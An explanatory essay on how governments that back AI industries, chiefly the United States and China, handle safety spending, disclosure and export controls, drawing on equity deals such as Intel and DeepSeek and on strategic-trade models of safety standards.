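# How state-backed AI industries handle safety spending, disclosure and exports

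## Which AI industries are state-backed, and what must their governments decide?

A state-backed AI industry consists of AI developers and suppliers that depend on a government for capital, computing power, orders, protection or market access. The government may or may not own shares in them. The industry is export-oriented when its firms or its government organise it around sales or adoption abroad. The United States and China have the two largest such industries, and the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, France and South Korea are building smaller ones.

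The products of state-backed AI industries range from chips and data-centre capacity to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments value these products for economic growth, military use and influence over other countries, but the products can also cause accidents, help criminals or strengthen a rival. A government that backs such an industry must therefore decide with the firms how much to spend on safety, what to disclose and to whom, and which advanced capabilities can be exported.

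### Forms of backing

Equity is the most visible form of state backing, but the size of a government's stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel announced that the stake would be passive, with no board seat and no special right to information, and that the government would vote with the board on most matters.

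A golden share gives a government large rights through a tiny holding. China's media regulator advised state groups in 2016 to ask for at least 1 per cent of a firm, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). A fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. The Standard's *China takes stake in Tencent unit* reported that a state entity paid 600,000 yuan, less than $100,000, for 1 per cent of a Tencent subsidiary. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology policy, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that earlier deals at Sina and ByteDance let the government appoint a director and veto important decisions. The US government has a golden share in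 US Steel, which lets it veto plant closures without owning ordinary equity, according to the news outlet SAN.

Governments often back AI firms without owning them. A government can lend below market rates, make grants, or build data centres and allot their computing power to chosen firms. It can also place orders. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of China and the United States by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, puts major US federal agencies' commitments to cloud computing contracts at roughly $7 billion in the 2022 fiscal year. Most such money goes to the few large firms that also dominate AI. A government can finance exports through an agency such as the Export-Import Bank of the United States, which lends to foreign buyers and guarantees their loans. It can also protect its firms from foreign rivals by closing the home market, or from regulation by granting exemptions.

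State backing is a matter of degree. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created the AI company Humain. The US government owns no part of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but in June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, so the company needs its consent to reach some customers. "Dependence for market access" is too broad a test by itself, because it would include every exporter that has ever applied for a licence. The label "state-backed" is useful where the government also promotes the industry and uses its powers to steer it. The leading US developers meet that test, even though the US government is not a shareholder in any of them.

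### China

China's main AI investment vehicle is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. It began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund. Zhang argued in The Wire China that it also took over that fund's purpose of reducing reliance on foreign suppliers, with investments ranging from chip design to AI applications.

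In June 2026 the fund bought into DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose cheap and capable models had unsettled American investors early in 2025. DeepSeek's first outside financing raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which the fund contributed about 980 million yuan, or 2 per cent. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, citing people familiar with the deal, reported that the fund had at one point planned to lead the round. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, personally put in about 20 billion yuan. Other investors had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages, without votes and with their money locked in for five years. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* identified the state fund as the one exception, with a direct holding and votes. But at a valuation above $50 billion, its investment of about $150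 million bought at most 0.3 per cent of the company. Liang had held nearly 90 per cent before the round.

State investors first put large sums into DeepSeek in its second funding round. Company records from November 2026 list 31 new investors, including the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, in a holding vehicle that owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*; 郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). DeepSeek has not published the amounts, but press reports put the round at 105.5 billion yuan (almost $16 billion) and the company's value at 615.5 billion yuan. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), citing the technology outlet The Information, reports that state investors supplied about 27 per cent of the round, compared with 2 per cent of the first. That is about 28 billion yuan, nearly thirty times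 what the national fund invested in June, and equals a little under 5 per cent of the company. None of that second-round money carries voting rights.

The Chinese state has therefore paid a lot for very little formal control. Zhang, writing while the first deal was still under negotiation, suggested that the state might invest to tie DeepSeek's product development to Chinese chips, so that DeepSeek's popularity would create demand for those chips at home and abroad. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on chips from Huawei, China's leading alternative to the American chip designer Nvidia. But according to Mint, DeepSeek was already helping Huawei adapt its chips before any state fund owned a share. US trade restrictions gave DeepSeek its own strong reason to do so. Its need for domestic computing power probably ties it to the government's plans more closely than the shares do.

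DeepSeek is also only one firm among many. Jernite and colleagues found that 15 organisations in China and 4 in the United States had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the sharing site Hugging Face since the start of 2025. The count leaves out American developers that keep their large models private, so it measures openness as much as capacity. Still, it fits their broader finding that Chinese policy spreads support across many competitors, through state-owned enterprises and public computing hubs, and uses competition rules to stop any one private firm from dominating a sector. The golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units come from an older effort by the internet regulator to influence what streaming services and browsers showed. The shares are in media subsidiaries, which don't include the teams that build models.

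### The United States

American public ownership is newer and less planned. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 41 companies in which the federal government held stakes by December 2026 (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). The stakes include about 2 per cent of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and holdings in several mining firms. The Trump administration built this portfolio without legislation, whereas earlier administrations mostly took such stakes during a war or financial crisis and with the approval of Congress.

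The government paid for its Intel shares mostly with money it already owed: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure defence chips. It received the shares at $20.47 each, along with a five-year option on another 5 per cent. It can use the option only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips, falls below 51 per cent. This lets the government penalise a sale of the factories without having a vote on Intel's board.

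Documents from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that the US government put pressure on Intel, although it is a passive owner on paper. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes board materials in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against "thinking that this is a negotiation". They also record advice that a refusal would "have consequences", and that a friendly administration could help Intel, including with customers. The full meeting notes remain under seal, but the quoted material is good evidence that a government's influence over a firm can far exceed its rights under the share agreement, because its power to withhold grants and find customers lies outside that agreement.

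The idea of public stakes in AI developers began with OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched it to the administration in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in June 2026. By then senior officials were discussing how to arrange it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting the shares into savings accounts for children, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, Semafor reported the same month. In July it emerged that OpenAI had offered a 5 per cent stake in itself, worth about $43 billion. Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and others to contribute the same share to a public fund modelled on the one that pays Alaskans a dividend from oil. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public half the voting shares in the largest AI companies.

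No deal had followed by early December. In late September, President Trump said he would not nationalise the leading developers but "might" buy shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in the company. Executives at Microsoft and Meta have shown little enthusiasm for the idea, and a public fund would probably need an act of Congress. Attention has since moved to Nvidia. Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in it but worried about the legal risks, and Primack reported that senior White House officials said people should take such remarks seriously. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, are likely to investigate the existing stakes in 2027.

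For now the US government influences AI developers chiefly through its power to buy their services or stop buying them, examine their models before release, and decide which foreigners may use them.

### The Gulf, France and South Korea

In the United Arab Emirates, the state invests in AI at home and abroad. The Abu Dhabi group G42 builds data centres and models. Its shareholders include the sovereign fund Mubadala. The group's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. Mubadala and G42 founded MGX, an investment company that has invested in OpenAI. A government research body, the Technology Innovation Institute, publishes the Falcon family of models for anyone to download.

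Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Humain builds data centres and Arabic-language models and wants to sell computing power to customers abroad. Both Gulf states rely on American chips, so they depend on American export licences.

France's leading developer, Mistral AI, is a private company. The public investment bank Bpifrance holds a minority stake, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became the largest shareholder in 2025. The French government also backs Mistral by buying from it, notably through the armed forces ministry.

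South Korea has AI developers compete for public resources. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by firms such as SK Telecom, LG and Naver, to build national models. The ministry supplies chips and data, and it drops teams that do poorly in periodic evaluations.

### Weights, hosted access and licences

How a model is supplied matters a great deal for safety, disclosure and exports. Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable computers and alter it, for instance by retraining it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

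Under hosted access, the provider keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers, and customers use it over the internet. The provider can check who the customer is, keep records, block some uses, repair a fault for everyone at once, and close an account. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and gives up all of those powers over the copies. DeepSeek sells hosted access to V4 and also publishes the weights, so a foreign company can choose between sending its data to DeepSeek and running the model on its own machines. A developer can also install weights in a customer's data centre under contract, which leaves it with legal rights over the copy but less practical control than it has with hosted access.

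An export control requires a government licence before a listed item, technology or form of access goes to foreigners. The exporter applies, and officials consider the product, the buyer and the likely use. They may approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as security standards for the data centre. If the government withdraws a licence for hosted access after the sale, the provider can cut the customer off, but nobody can recall a model file that thousands of people have copied.

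### The three decisions and who takes them

Safety spending means the money, staff and computing power that a developer or government uses to reduce harm from a product, and the delay it accepts for the same purpose. Delay counts because a month of testing can cost more in lost sales than in testers' wages. Developers make most of these choices when they set budgets and release dates, but a regulator can set a minimum, a ministry can make testing a condition of a contract, and a government can pay for tests itself. In the United States, a 2026 executive order created a voluntary review of new models. Semafor reported that officials then told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that had been doing similar work, to stop while they implemented the order.

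Disclosure means giving information about capabilities, risks, tests or accidents to someone outside the firm. A developer may, for example, show a security service how its model performs at hacking, give customers a summary and tell the public nothing. The firm usually decides first what to disclose, but regulators can compel it to reveal more, and security services may press it to reveal less. A larger stake does not necessarily give a government more access to information. The US government became Intel's largest shareholder without gaining any information rights, while a Chinese golden share of 1 per cent can come with a board seat.

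Firms also make the first decision about exports, since they choose where to sell, but the state has its clearest veto over exports. Commerce ministries normally issue the licences, with advice from defence and intelligence officials. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, Trump put Lutnick in charge, and the national cyber director joined the talks with the company. The Commerce Department thus negotiates equity stakes, houses a centre for testing models and licenses their export, which creates an obvious conflict between owning and regulating.

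Decisions about safety spending, disclosure and exports limit one another. A developer that publishes a model's weights both discloses and exports the model, and can undo neither. It also has to finish its safety work before release, because it cannot fix the copies afterwards. A provider of hosted access can spend less at first and fix problems as they appear, if it monitors for them. Safety testing also requires a decision about disclosure, because results that would reassure a foreign buyer may also show an attacker where the model is weak. In that case a security service has grounds to keep the results secret, which may hurt the sale. Refusing an export licence removes income that could have paid for more testing.

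State ownership can hinder exports. Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel warns shareholders that the US government's 10% stake could hurt*. The company earned 76 per cent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, including 29 per cent from China. An AI developer with a similar spread of customers would face the same risk, and foreign governments may be even more wary of a model that handles their data.

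### Three accounts of industrial policy

Scholars disagree about why governments back industries, and their explanations fall into three broad groups. In the mercantilist explanation, states use industry and trade to gain power and wealth relative to other states. In the market explanation, policy results from market failures or from bargaining among firms, voters and officials. In the class-based explanation, it results from the interests of capital owners and workers and the conflict between them.

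## Will a state that seeks power through exports cut safety to win sales?

A government that backs exporters to gain power over other states, as in the mercantilist explanation of industrial policy, will not necessarily cut safety rules, even though they can look like a handicap. Mercantilist writers also wanted quality inspections, subsidies and limits on what left the country. In modern trade theory, a government gains from weak standards only under particular conditions.

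### Power and plenty

Mercantilism is a later label for the trade doctrines of European states between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. Historians have disagreed about whether rulers wanted wealth for its own sake or only as a means to power. The economist Jacob Viner argued in a 1948 essay that they wanted both wealth and power. As Safran (2012) summarises the essay, mercantilists thought that each brought the other and that the two aims were in harmony. Viner added that a state might still have to give up income for a time for its military security. Magnusson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Mercantilism*, also concludes that mercantilism was about both wealth and power.

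Viner's exception matters for advanced technology. A mercantilist government wants export revenue, but it has good reason to refuse a sale that would strengthen a military rival.

Mercantilists also judged their success by comparison with others. Viner, quoted in DBx's blog post *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2018), writes that they believed "what mattered was not the absolute quantity but the relative quantity" of money. A government that thinks this way benefits when a rival loses income, even if its own income stays the same.

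Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary, applied similar reasoning to a country with little industry. His *Report on Manufactures* (1791) links manufacturing to national "independence and security" and describes how the United States struggled to supply itself during the War of Independence. Hamilton considered bounties, or direct subsidies, one of the most effective ways to encourage industry. An import duty helps a producer's sales at home but not abroad. He was more cautious about banning exports of raw materials. A ban could stop foreign manufacturers from using a country's own materials to compete with it, but it also lowered the income of those who produced the materials.

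Encyclopedia.com's *Congressional Report on Manufactures* notes that Hamilton expected the federal government to regulate industries to guarantee quality and safety. His 1791 report recommended official inspection of manufactured goods, partly because a good reputation would help them sell. Mercantilists have thus had a commercial argument for strict standards for more than two centuries.

The German economist Friedrich List wrote that a nation "must sacrifice some present advantages" to build up its skills and productive capacity (quoted in Liberty Fund's *Friedrich List and Manufacturing Power*). His *National System of Political Economy* (1841) called for free trade among the German states and tariffs to protect young German industries from foreign competition. A government that follows List will accept years of low profits if they leave it with a stronger industry.

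In *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987), the political scientist Robert Gilpin defined economic nationalism as the view that economic activity should serve the state's interests. He distinguished a defensive version, which protects a country's security, from an aggressive one, which uses trade to expand at others' expense. Eric Helleiner showed in *The Neomercantilists* (2021) that such thinking had many sources outside Europe. One was Zheng Guanying, a Chinese merchant and reformer who in the late nineteenth century urged China to wage "commercial war" against foreign powers.

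### China as a platform state

Zhang and S. Alex Yang, who studies operations at London Business School, offer a recent account of Chinese policy that fits this tradition. In *China scaling AI like platform company* (Yang and Zhang, 2026), they argue that the Chinese government runs its most innovative industries in a similar way to a platform company such as Apple, which organises a market without owning most of the sellers. The government sets the direction, arranges purchases and coordinates standards, then lets private firms compete.

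Zhang described three stages, "grow, govern, and guard", in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. In the growth stage, the government attracts firms and customers. It gave electric cars free parking and priority on busy roads, and tied subsidies to the use of Chinese batteries. Within about five years, Chinese battery costs had fallen below Japanese and Korean costs. Many firms enter such industries, and many later fail. More than 400 electric vehicle makers have left the market since 2018, according to the Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State* (2026).

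Once an industry has grown, the government regulates how its firms deal with one another and restricts the movement of data, talent, technology and capital to protect what they have built. Zhang told The Innovator that the government reportedly holds the passports of top AI researchers and discourages some scientists from publishing in leading international journals. It worries especially about firms that move to Singapore to sell to Western customers. It also forced Meta and the AI company Manus to undo Meta's purchase of the company.

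Profit is a poor measure of success in such a system. China controls more than 80 per cent of the solar-panel supply chain, but many of its solar firms are struggling. Yang and Zhang argue that the benefits go to the wider economy through lower costs, faster learning and stronger supply chains. They see Chinese AI following a similar path, with developers under heavy financial pressure.

Firms with thin margins have little to spend on safety, and a government that accepts their losses may not notice what safety work they cut. But a platform owner has reason to stop one bad product from driving customers away from the others. A government that owns part of an AI developer also has a conflict of interest as its regulator. Zhang warned in The Wire China that such a government may hesitate to act against the developer on safety.

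The platform comparison makes Chinese policy look more orderly than it is. Yang and Zhang themselves mention misguided investments and chronic overcapacity. Lawfare dates the combination of subsidies, controlled market access and barriers to exit to the early 2000s, so the comparison may describe an old policy in new terms. The policy is also hard to copy. Zhang argues that it needs a government able to overcome resistance and a home market large enough for many firms to experiment. The Gulf states may have such governments, but their home markets are far too small.

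### How a subsidy can shift profit

Mercantilist texts explain why a government wants its firms to win foreign sales, but they don't show that subsidizing those sales leaves the country better off. In 1985, James Brander and Barbara Spencer argued that it can in industries with few firms, where each firm's profit depends on what the others do. Brander sets out the argument in detail in *Strategic Trade Policy* (1995).

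Suppose two firms from different countries sell the same product in a third country. Each firm decides how much to supply. The price, after production costs, is 100 minus their total sales. With no government help, each firm sells 33.3 units at a price of 33.3 and earns about 1,111.

Now suppose that one government pays its firm 25 for every unit it exports. The firm expands its sales to 50 units, the price drops, and the rival cuts its sales to 25 units. The first country's profit, net of the subsidy, is 1,250, and the rival's profit falls to 625. The firm could not have done this alone. If it had merely announced that it would sell 50 units, the rival would not have believed it, because selling that many without the subsidy was not in the firm's interest.

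The other government can do the same. If both choose their best subsidy, each pays 20 per unit, each firm sells 40 units, and each country ends up with 800. Both exporting countries are worse off than if neither had paid a subsidy, but neither government gains by stopping on its own. Buyers benefit from the low price.

The argument depends heavily on how firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that its conclusion reverses when firms set prices instead of quantities. If a government taxes its exporter, the exporter charges more, and the rival can then charge more too. Both firms earn higher profits, so the best policy is a tax. Brander concludes that governments may find it hard in practice to know even whether to tax or subsidise.

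A subsidy changes the rival's behaviour only if the government commits to it before the firms decide what to do. Brander recounts testimony to Congress that firms such as Boeing set their prices before the Export-Import Bank decided how much help to give foreign buyers. A firm that sets its price first can raise it and expect the government to make up the difference.

### Weak safety rules as a substitute for subsidies

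Barrett (1994), in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, extended the argument to environmental standards. A government that cannot subsidise an exporter can still lower the exporter's costs by letting it pollute. Barrett calls a standard "weak" if preventing a little more pollution would cost less than the damage avoided. The same reasoning applies to any safety measure that costs the firm money and prevents harm to others.

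Suppose each firm in the two-firm example spends s on safety for every unit it sells. Each unit causes harm of (20 − s)²/20, which falls on the exporting country and which the firm ignores. Harm per unit falls from 20 with no safety spending to zero at s = 20. The sum of safety spending and harm is lowest at s = 10, where a small increase in spending reduces harm by about the same amount. The total there is 15 per unit, with 10 in spending and 5 in remaining harm.

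Each government sets s for its own firm before the firms choose their quantities. If the home firm spends s₁ and its rival spends s₂, the home firm sells (100 − 2s₁ + s₂)/3 units. Its profit is the square of that number. The home government chooses the s₁ that maximizes profit minus harm.

If both governments set a safety standard of 10, each firm sells 30 units and each country gains 750. If one government lowers its standard to 8.2, its firm sells 31.2 units and its country's gain rises to about 756, while the rival's falls to about 717. The rival then has the same reason to cut, and both governments settle at about 8.2, where the product is less safe and each country gains about 723 instead of 750.

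If the two governments together chose the safety standard that maximised their combined gain, they would set it at about 13.6, and each of their countries would gain about 770. That standard is stricter than the one that minimises cost plus harm, because when both countries spend more on safety, the price rises and buyers in the third country pay two-thirds of the extra cost. The exporters would be acting partly as a cartel, so their agreement might not suit their customers.

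The result changes if the firms compete on price. Suppose the two products differ somewhat, and demand for each is 100 minus its own price plus half the rival's price. A stricter standard makes the home firm charge more, and the rival then raises its own price. Each government acting alone now chooses a standard of about 11.0, which is slightly too strict.

| How governments choose the standard | Firms compete on quantity | Firms compete on price |
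|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Both act jointly | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Each acts alone, and half the harm falls abroad | 0 | 2.4 |
| Each acts alone and counts half the rival's profit as a loss | 5.5 | 9.7 |

The safety standard depends most on where the harm falls. If half the harm falls on foreign buyers and each government ignores that half, the standard drops to zero under quantity competition. This happens whenever the exporting country bears less than about 56 per cent of the harm. Price competition helps little, since the standard still falls to about 2.4.

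The governments in Brander's and Barrett's models care only about their own country's gain, but Viner's mercantilists also cared about their position relative to others. The last row of the table adds this concern. A government that counts half its rival's profit as a loss would choose a safety level of about 5.5 under quantity competition. Under price competition it would choose 9.7, so the slight excess of safety disappears.

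Sturm and Ulph (2002), in *Environment, Trade, Political Economy and Imperfect Information*, review this literature and reject the idea of a general "race to the bottom". They point out that weak standards harm the country that adopts them, so a government will stop cutting well before it abandons standards altogether, at least when its own population bears the harm. They also report studies in which environmental rules had little effect on trade patterns. If safety rules have a similarly small effect on AI sales, governments have less to gain by relaxing them than in the example, where safety makes up a quarter of the price at s = 10.

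#### Why subsidies work better

Barrett finds that a weak standard is a less efficient way to compete than an export or research subsidy, because a subsidy lowers an exporter's costs without making its product more dangerous. The trade economist J. Peter Neary shows that a government free to choose the best export subsidy should also set the efficient safety standard, using the subsidy to win sales and the standard to prevent harm.

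In the example, if both governments were free to subsidise, they would require s = 10 and pay a subsidy of 12 per unit. Remaining harm would fall from about 7 per unit to 5, but each country would gain only 578, compared with 723 when governments could compete only through their standards.

The result assumes that a government can raise money at no extra cost. Taxes usually discourage some work or investment, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. Brander cites estimates of $1.17 to $1.56 for each dollar raised. Even at $1.17, the best subsidy in the example drops from 12 to about 0.6 and the safety standard falls back to 8.3, which removes most of the protection that subsidies seemed to offer.

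A government's incentive to weaken safety rules depends partly on its finances. A Gulf state can pay for computing power out of oil revenue without raising taxes, so it has less reason to compete through weak safety rules. A government with a large deficit may find a regulatory exemption more attractive, because the exemption does not appear in its budget.

Trade law also steers governments towards research subsidies. Brander notes that international trade rules ban export subsidies but not research subsidies. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger found that research subsidies could help a country's firms whether they compete on quantity or price, provided that research lowers expected costs without making them more uncertain. Governments that fund AI research can therefore help their developers compete without lowering safety standards.

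The number of exporters also matters. When a country has several exporters, part of what one gains comes from the others, so the government may prefer a tax or a strict standard to hold them all back. If one country had two exporters and its rival had one, with everything else as in the quantity example, the first country would choose a standard of about 11.0 and its rival would choose about 7.4.

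China has many AI developers, so this effect could give its government a reason to be stricter. Its current campaign against excessive competition, which the Sinica Podcast discusses, follows similar logic. But a government that cares more about spreading its technology than about profit may welcome the resulting low prices.

### Which kind of competition do AI sales resemble?

AI developers publish prices for hosted access and often cut them to attract customers. Their models also differ in ability, speed and language, like the products in the price example. Zhang told The Innovator that access to Chinese models is very cheap and that most Chinese developers are not making money from open-source models. On this evidence, a government might have little reason to weaken standards.

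But a developer can serve only so many customers at its published price, because hosted access needs chips, electricity and data centres that firms must arrange long in advance. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which first build capacity and then compete on price can reach the same result as firms that compete on quantity. Chinese developers face chip shortages, which Yang and Zhang say the government is trying to ease with a national computing grid. While computing power is scarce, sales of the most capable hosted models probably resemble quantity competition.

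Open-weight models are closer to the case where companies compete on price. Many companies can download the same model and offer it to customers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. The developer earns little from each use, so its government has little profit to gain by relaxing safety standards.

But if cheap Chinese models serve mainly to sell Chinese chips, as Zhang argues, the contest over chips matters more. Chip sales depend on factory capacity, so the quantity case fits them better. A safety rule that slowed the spread of Chinese models could then reduce the country's chip sales, even if the models made no money.

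Price competition is less reassuring because developers also compete through research. Safety requirements that delay experiments or use up computing power act like a tax on research. Bagwell and Staiger's argument for research subsidies holds under both kinds of competition, so a government may want to remove such a tax under either. Ulph (1994), in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade - The Role of Market Conduct*, finds that when firms that compete on price also use research to influence their rivals, governments may set pollution taxes too low instead of too high.

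All these results depend on one government being able to change what a foreign firm does. In *Optimal Environmental Policy Differentials in Open Economies under Emissions Constraints*, Withagen, Florax and Mulatu (2007) study countries that must keep their total emissions under a fixed limit. If such a country's government treats foreign supply as fixed, it has no strategic reason to regulate exporters more leniently than other firms. Governments may also lack influence over foreign AI firms. An American developer partway through a multi-year data-centre project is unlikely to cancel it because China has relaxed a testing rule.

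### Testing, reputation, disasters and races

The example treats safety as a cost that rises with every sale. Some AI safety measures work this way, such as filters that check each request or staff who vet each customer. But testing an AI model before release costs about the same whether the model has a hundred users or a hundred million. In Brander's model, a fixed cost lowers a firm's profit but doesn't change how much it sells, as long as the firm stays in business. Cutting a testing budget would therefore not take sales from a rival. A government that follows the profit-shifting argument should be most interested in reducing delay and the safety costs that rise with use.

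The example also leaves out reputation, since its buyers pay the same for a safe product as for a dangerous one. If customers can recognise safety and will pay for it, firms have their own reason to provide it, and a strict national standard may increase sales, as Hamilton expected. If customers cannot tell the difference, one bad product may hurt all of a country's exporters, which gives the government a reason to step in.

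The possibility of disaster changes the calculation in two opposing ways. In the example, harm is never more than 20 per unit and grows steadily with sales, but a dangerous AI capability could cause enormous harm after a single sale, including in the country that exported it. This gives a government a strong reason to insist on safety even if it cares nothing for foreigners. But if a rival's model could cause the same disaster, a strict standard at home gives only partial protection and may even shift sales to the less careful firm.

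An agreement between exporting governments would then be worth more than in the example, and it would not have to impose identical rules. Sturm and Ulph explain that countries with different circumstances can have different efficient standards, and that a common minimum may leave one of them worse off and give it a reason to refuse.

A race to be first puts the most pressure on safety. If the first country to develop a certain capability gained a lasting military or economic lead, a country that spent an extra month on testing could lose far more than a month of sales. Mercantilist governments, which care about relative power, would feel this pressure especially strongly. Whether AI offers such a lead is uncertain. Yang and Zhang suggest that the benefits might instead go to the country that uses cheap, adequate systems across its economy. In that case, a government could allow more time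 for testing its most advanced models, but it would object to safety rules that made everyday use expensive.

### Predictions for safety, disclosure and exports

If this account is right, a mercantilist government should spend readily to prevent harm to its own population, armed forces and infrastructure. It should spend much less to prevent harm to foreign users, unless that harm threatens sales or provokes retaliation. When public money is cheap, it should use subsidies rather than weak standards to support exports. When it does relax rules, it should start with those that delay a release or add to the cost of each use, and only later cut one-off tests. It might also accept stricter rules if its main rival adopted them too and it could check that the rival was complying. Steady spending to protect foreigners, with no commercial or security benefit, would be evidence against the account.

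In a mercantilist state, security officials would probably see a model's dangerous capabilities and weaknesses early, while foreign governments and the public would see much less. Zhang thinks that China's small stake in DeepSeek helps the government understand what the company is doing. Buyers would receive the test results that help to close a sale. A subsidy can discourage a foreign competitor only if the competitor knows about it, so the government also has a reason to publicise its financial support that does not apply to accidents.

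The account predicts that a state will sell finished products widely but tightly control whatever would help another country make its own. It would encourage foreigners to rent access to its models or buy its chips, and restrict which researchers, manufacturing tools and advanced techniques could leave the country. Open-weight releases are harder to explain, since they give away a valuable product. They make sense for a country that is behind, if they weaken the leader's profits, attract developers and create demand for the country's own hardware. If that is why China allows them, its government should become less willing to let firms publish their best weights as Chinese models catch up with American ones.

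## What follows if the state is correcting markets, or serving the firms it regulates?

A government may support AI firms because markets supply too little of something the country needs, or because the firms have persuaded it to. We would expect a government that is correcting market failures to fund safety research and require disclosure, and one that is serving its firms to weaken safety rules or shape them to keep out the firms' rivals.

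### Market failures in AI safety

In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) justify industrial policy on the grounds of externalities, coordination failures and the need for specialised public inputs. An externality is an effect on others that does not show up in a firm's own revenue. Effects on national security can be externalities, because a firm that buys foreign chips has no reason to consider how its choice affects the country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

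Safety research has externalities too. A developer that finds a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model pays the whole cost, but its competitors can copy the published method for free. Developers will therefore do too little of this research, or keep the results to themselves. The textbook remedy is a subsidy equal to the benefit to others.

In a coordination failure, two investments would each pay off only if the other also went ahead. For example, a testing company needs developers willing to open their models to it, and developers need a testing company that buyers trust. Juhász and colleagues point out that a government may not have to spend anything to solve this problem, because it can bring the parties together or guarantee their investments. Developers may also need an intermediary to share safety information, since sharing it directly could break antitrust law, as Ball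 (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

Public inputs are things like ports, training and roads, which governments have to design with particular industries in mind. For AI safety they might include secure computers for testing and officials who know enough about weapons to judge whether a model could help build one.

Disclosure rules can help buyers tell safe models from dangerous ones, but only if buyers can compare the published test results. That gives the government a reason to standardise the tests as well.

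The main objections to industrial policy are practical. Officials may not know where markets are failing, and firms may divert the support to themselves. Juhász and colleagues reply that a government need not pick winners every time, provided that it can withdraw support from losers. The US Energy Department guaranteed loans to both Solyndra, a solar company that failed, and Tesla. Withdrawing support may be harder with an AI developer that a government has promoted as the country's answer to foreign rivals.

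### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain?

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety AI firms would provide for profit alone. The model has one provider of a language model and several competing client firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the travel agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly. The firms act in this order:

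1. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and their total sales determine the prices.

A client's cost per unit sold is a + b/s^β, where s is the safety level of its version of the model. More safety training can reduce b/s^β but not a. The safety level is s = k + n^ρ, where k is the client's own safety data and n is the provider's. The provider's general data help every client at once, but they suit each client's task less well than the client's own data, so ρ is between 0 and 1.

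A client collects data until one more unit would cost more than it saves, which sets its target safety level. If the provider's data aren't enough to reach that level, the client collects the rest.

The provider benefits from safety only through its fees. Clients will pay more for a safer model, but bargaining gives the provider only a share of their gain. It bears the full cost of its own safety work, so it may invest too little. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each bargains alone, after the provider has spent the money.

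Suppose ten clients each have a target safety level of 8, ρ is one half, and a unit of data costs 1 whoever collects it. The clients pay flat subscription fees, and the provider gets half of their gains. The provider then chooses n = 6.25, which adds 2.5 to each client's safety level, and each client collects the other 5.5 units itself. The industry would make the most profit at n = 25, which adds 5 and leaves each client 3 units to collect. Safety reaches 8 in both cases, but if one unit of the provider's data comes free with the basic model, total spending is about 60 in the first case and 54 in the second.

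In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe. Underinvestment reduces safety when the provider could cheaply have made the products safer than its clients would choose to make them on their own.

The clients, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because part of what each gains is sales taken from its competitors. Stronger competition doesn't always mean more safety, because it also lowers the clients' profits, and with them the return on safety spending.

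#### Minimum standards, subsidies and liability

A minimum standard never lowers safety in Tsoy's model, but its effect depends on who has to meet it. In the example, a rule requiring the provider to collect 25 units of data would save the industry money but leave safety at 8, because the clients would collect less. It would raise safety only if it required more than 64 units. A rule that every finished product must reach 10 would raise safety directly, with the clients collecting the extra data.

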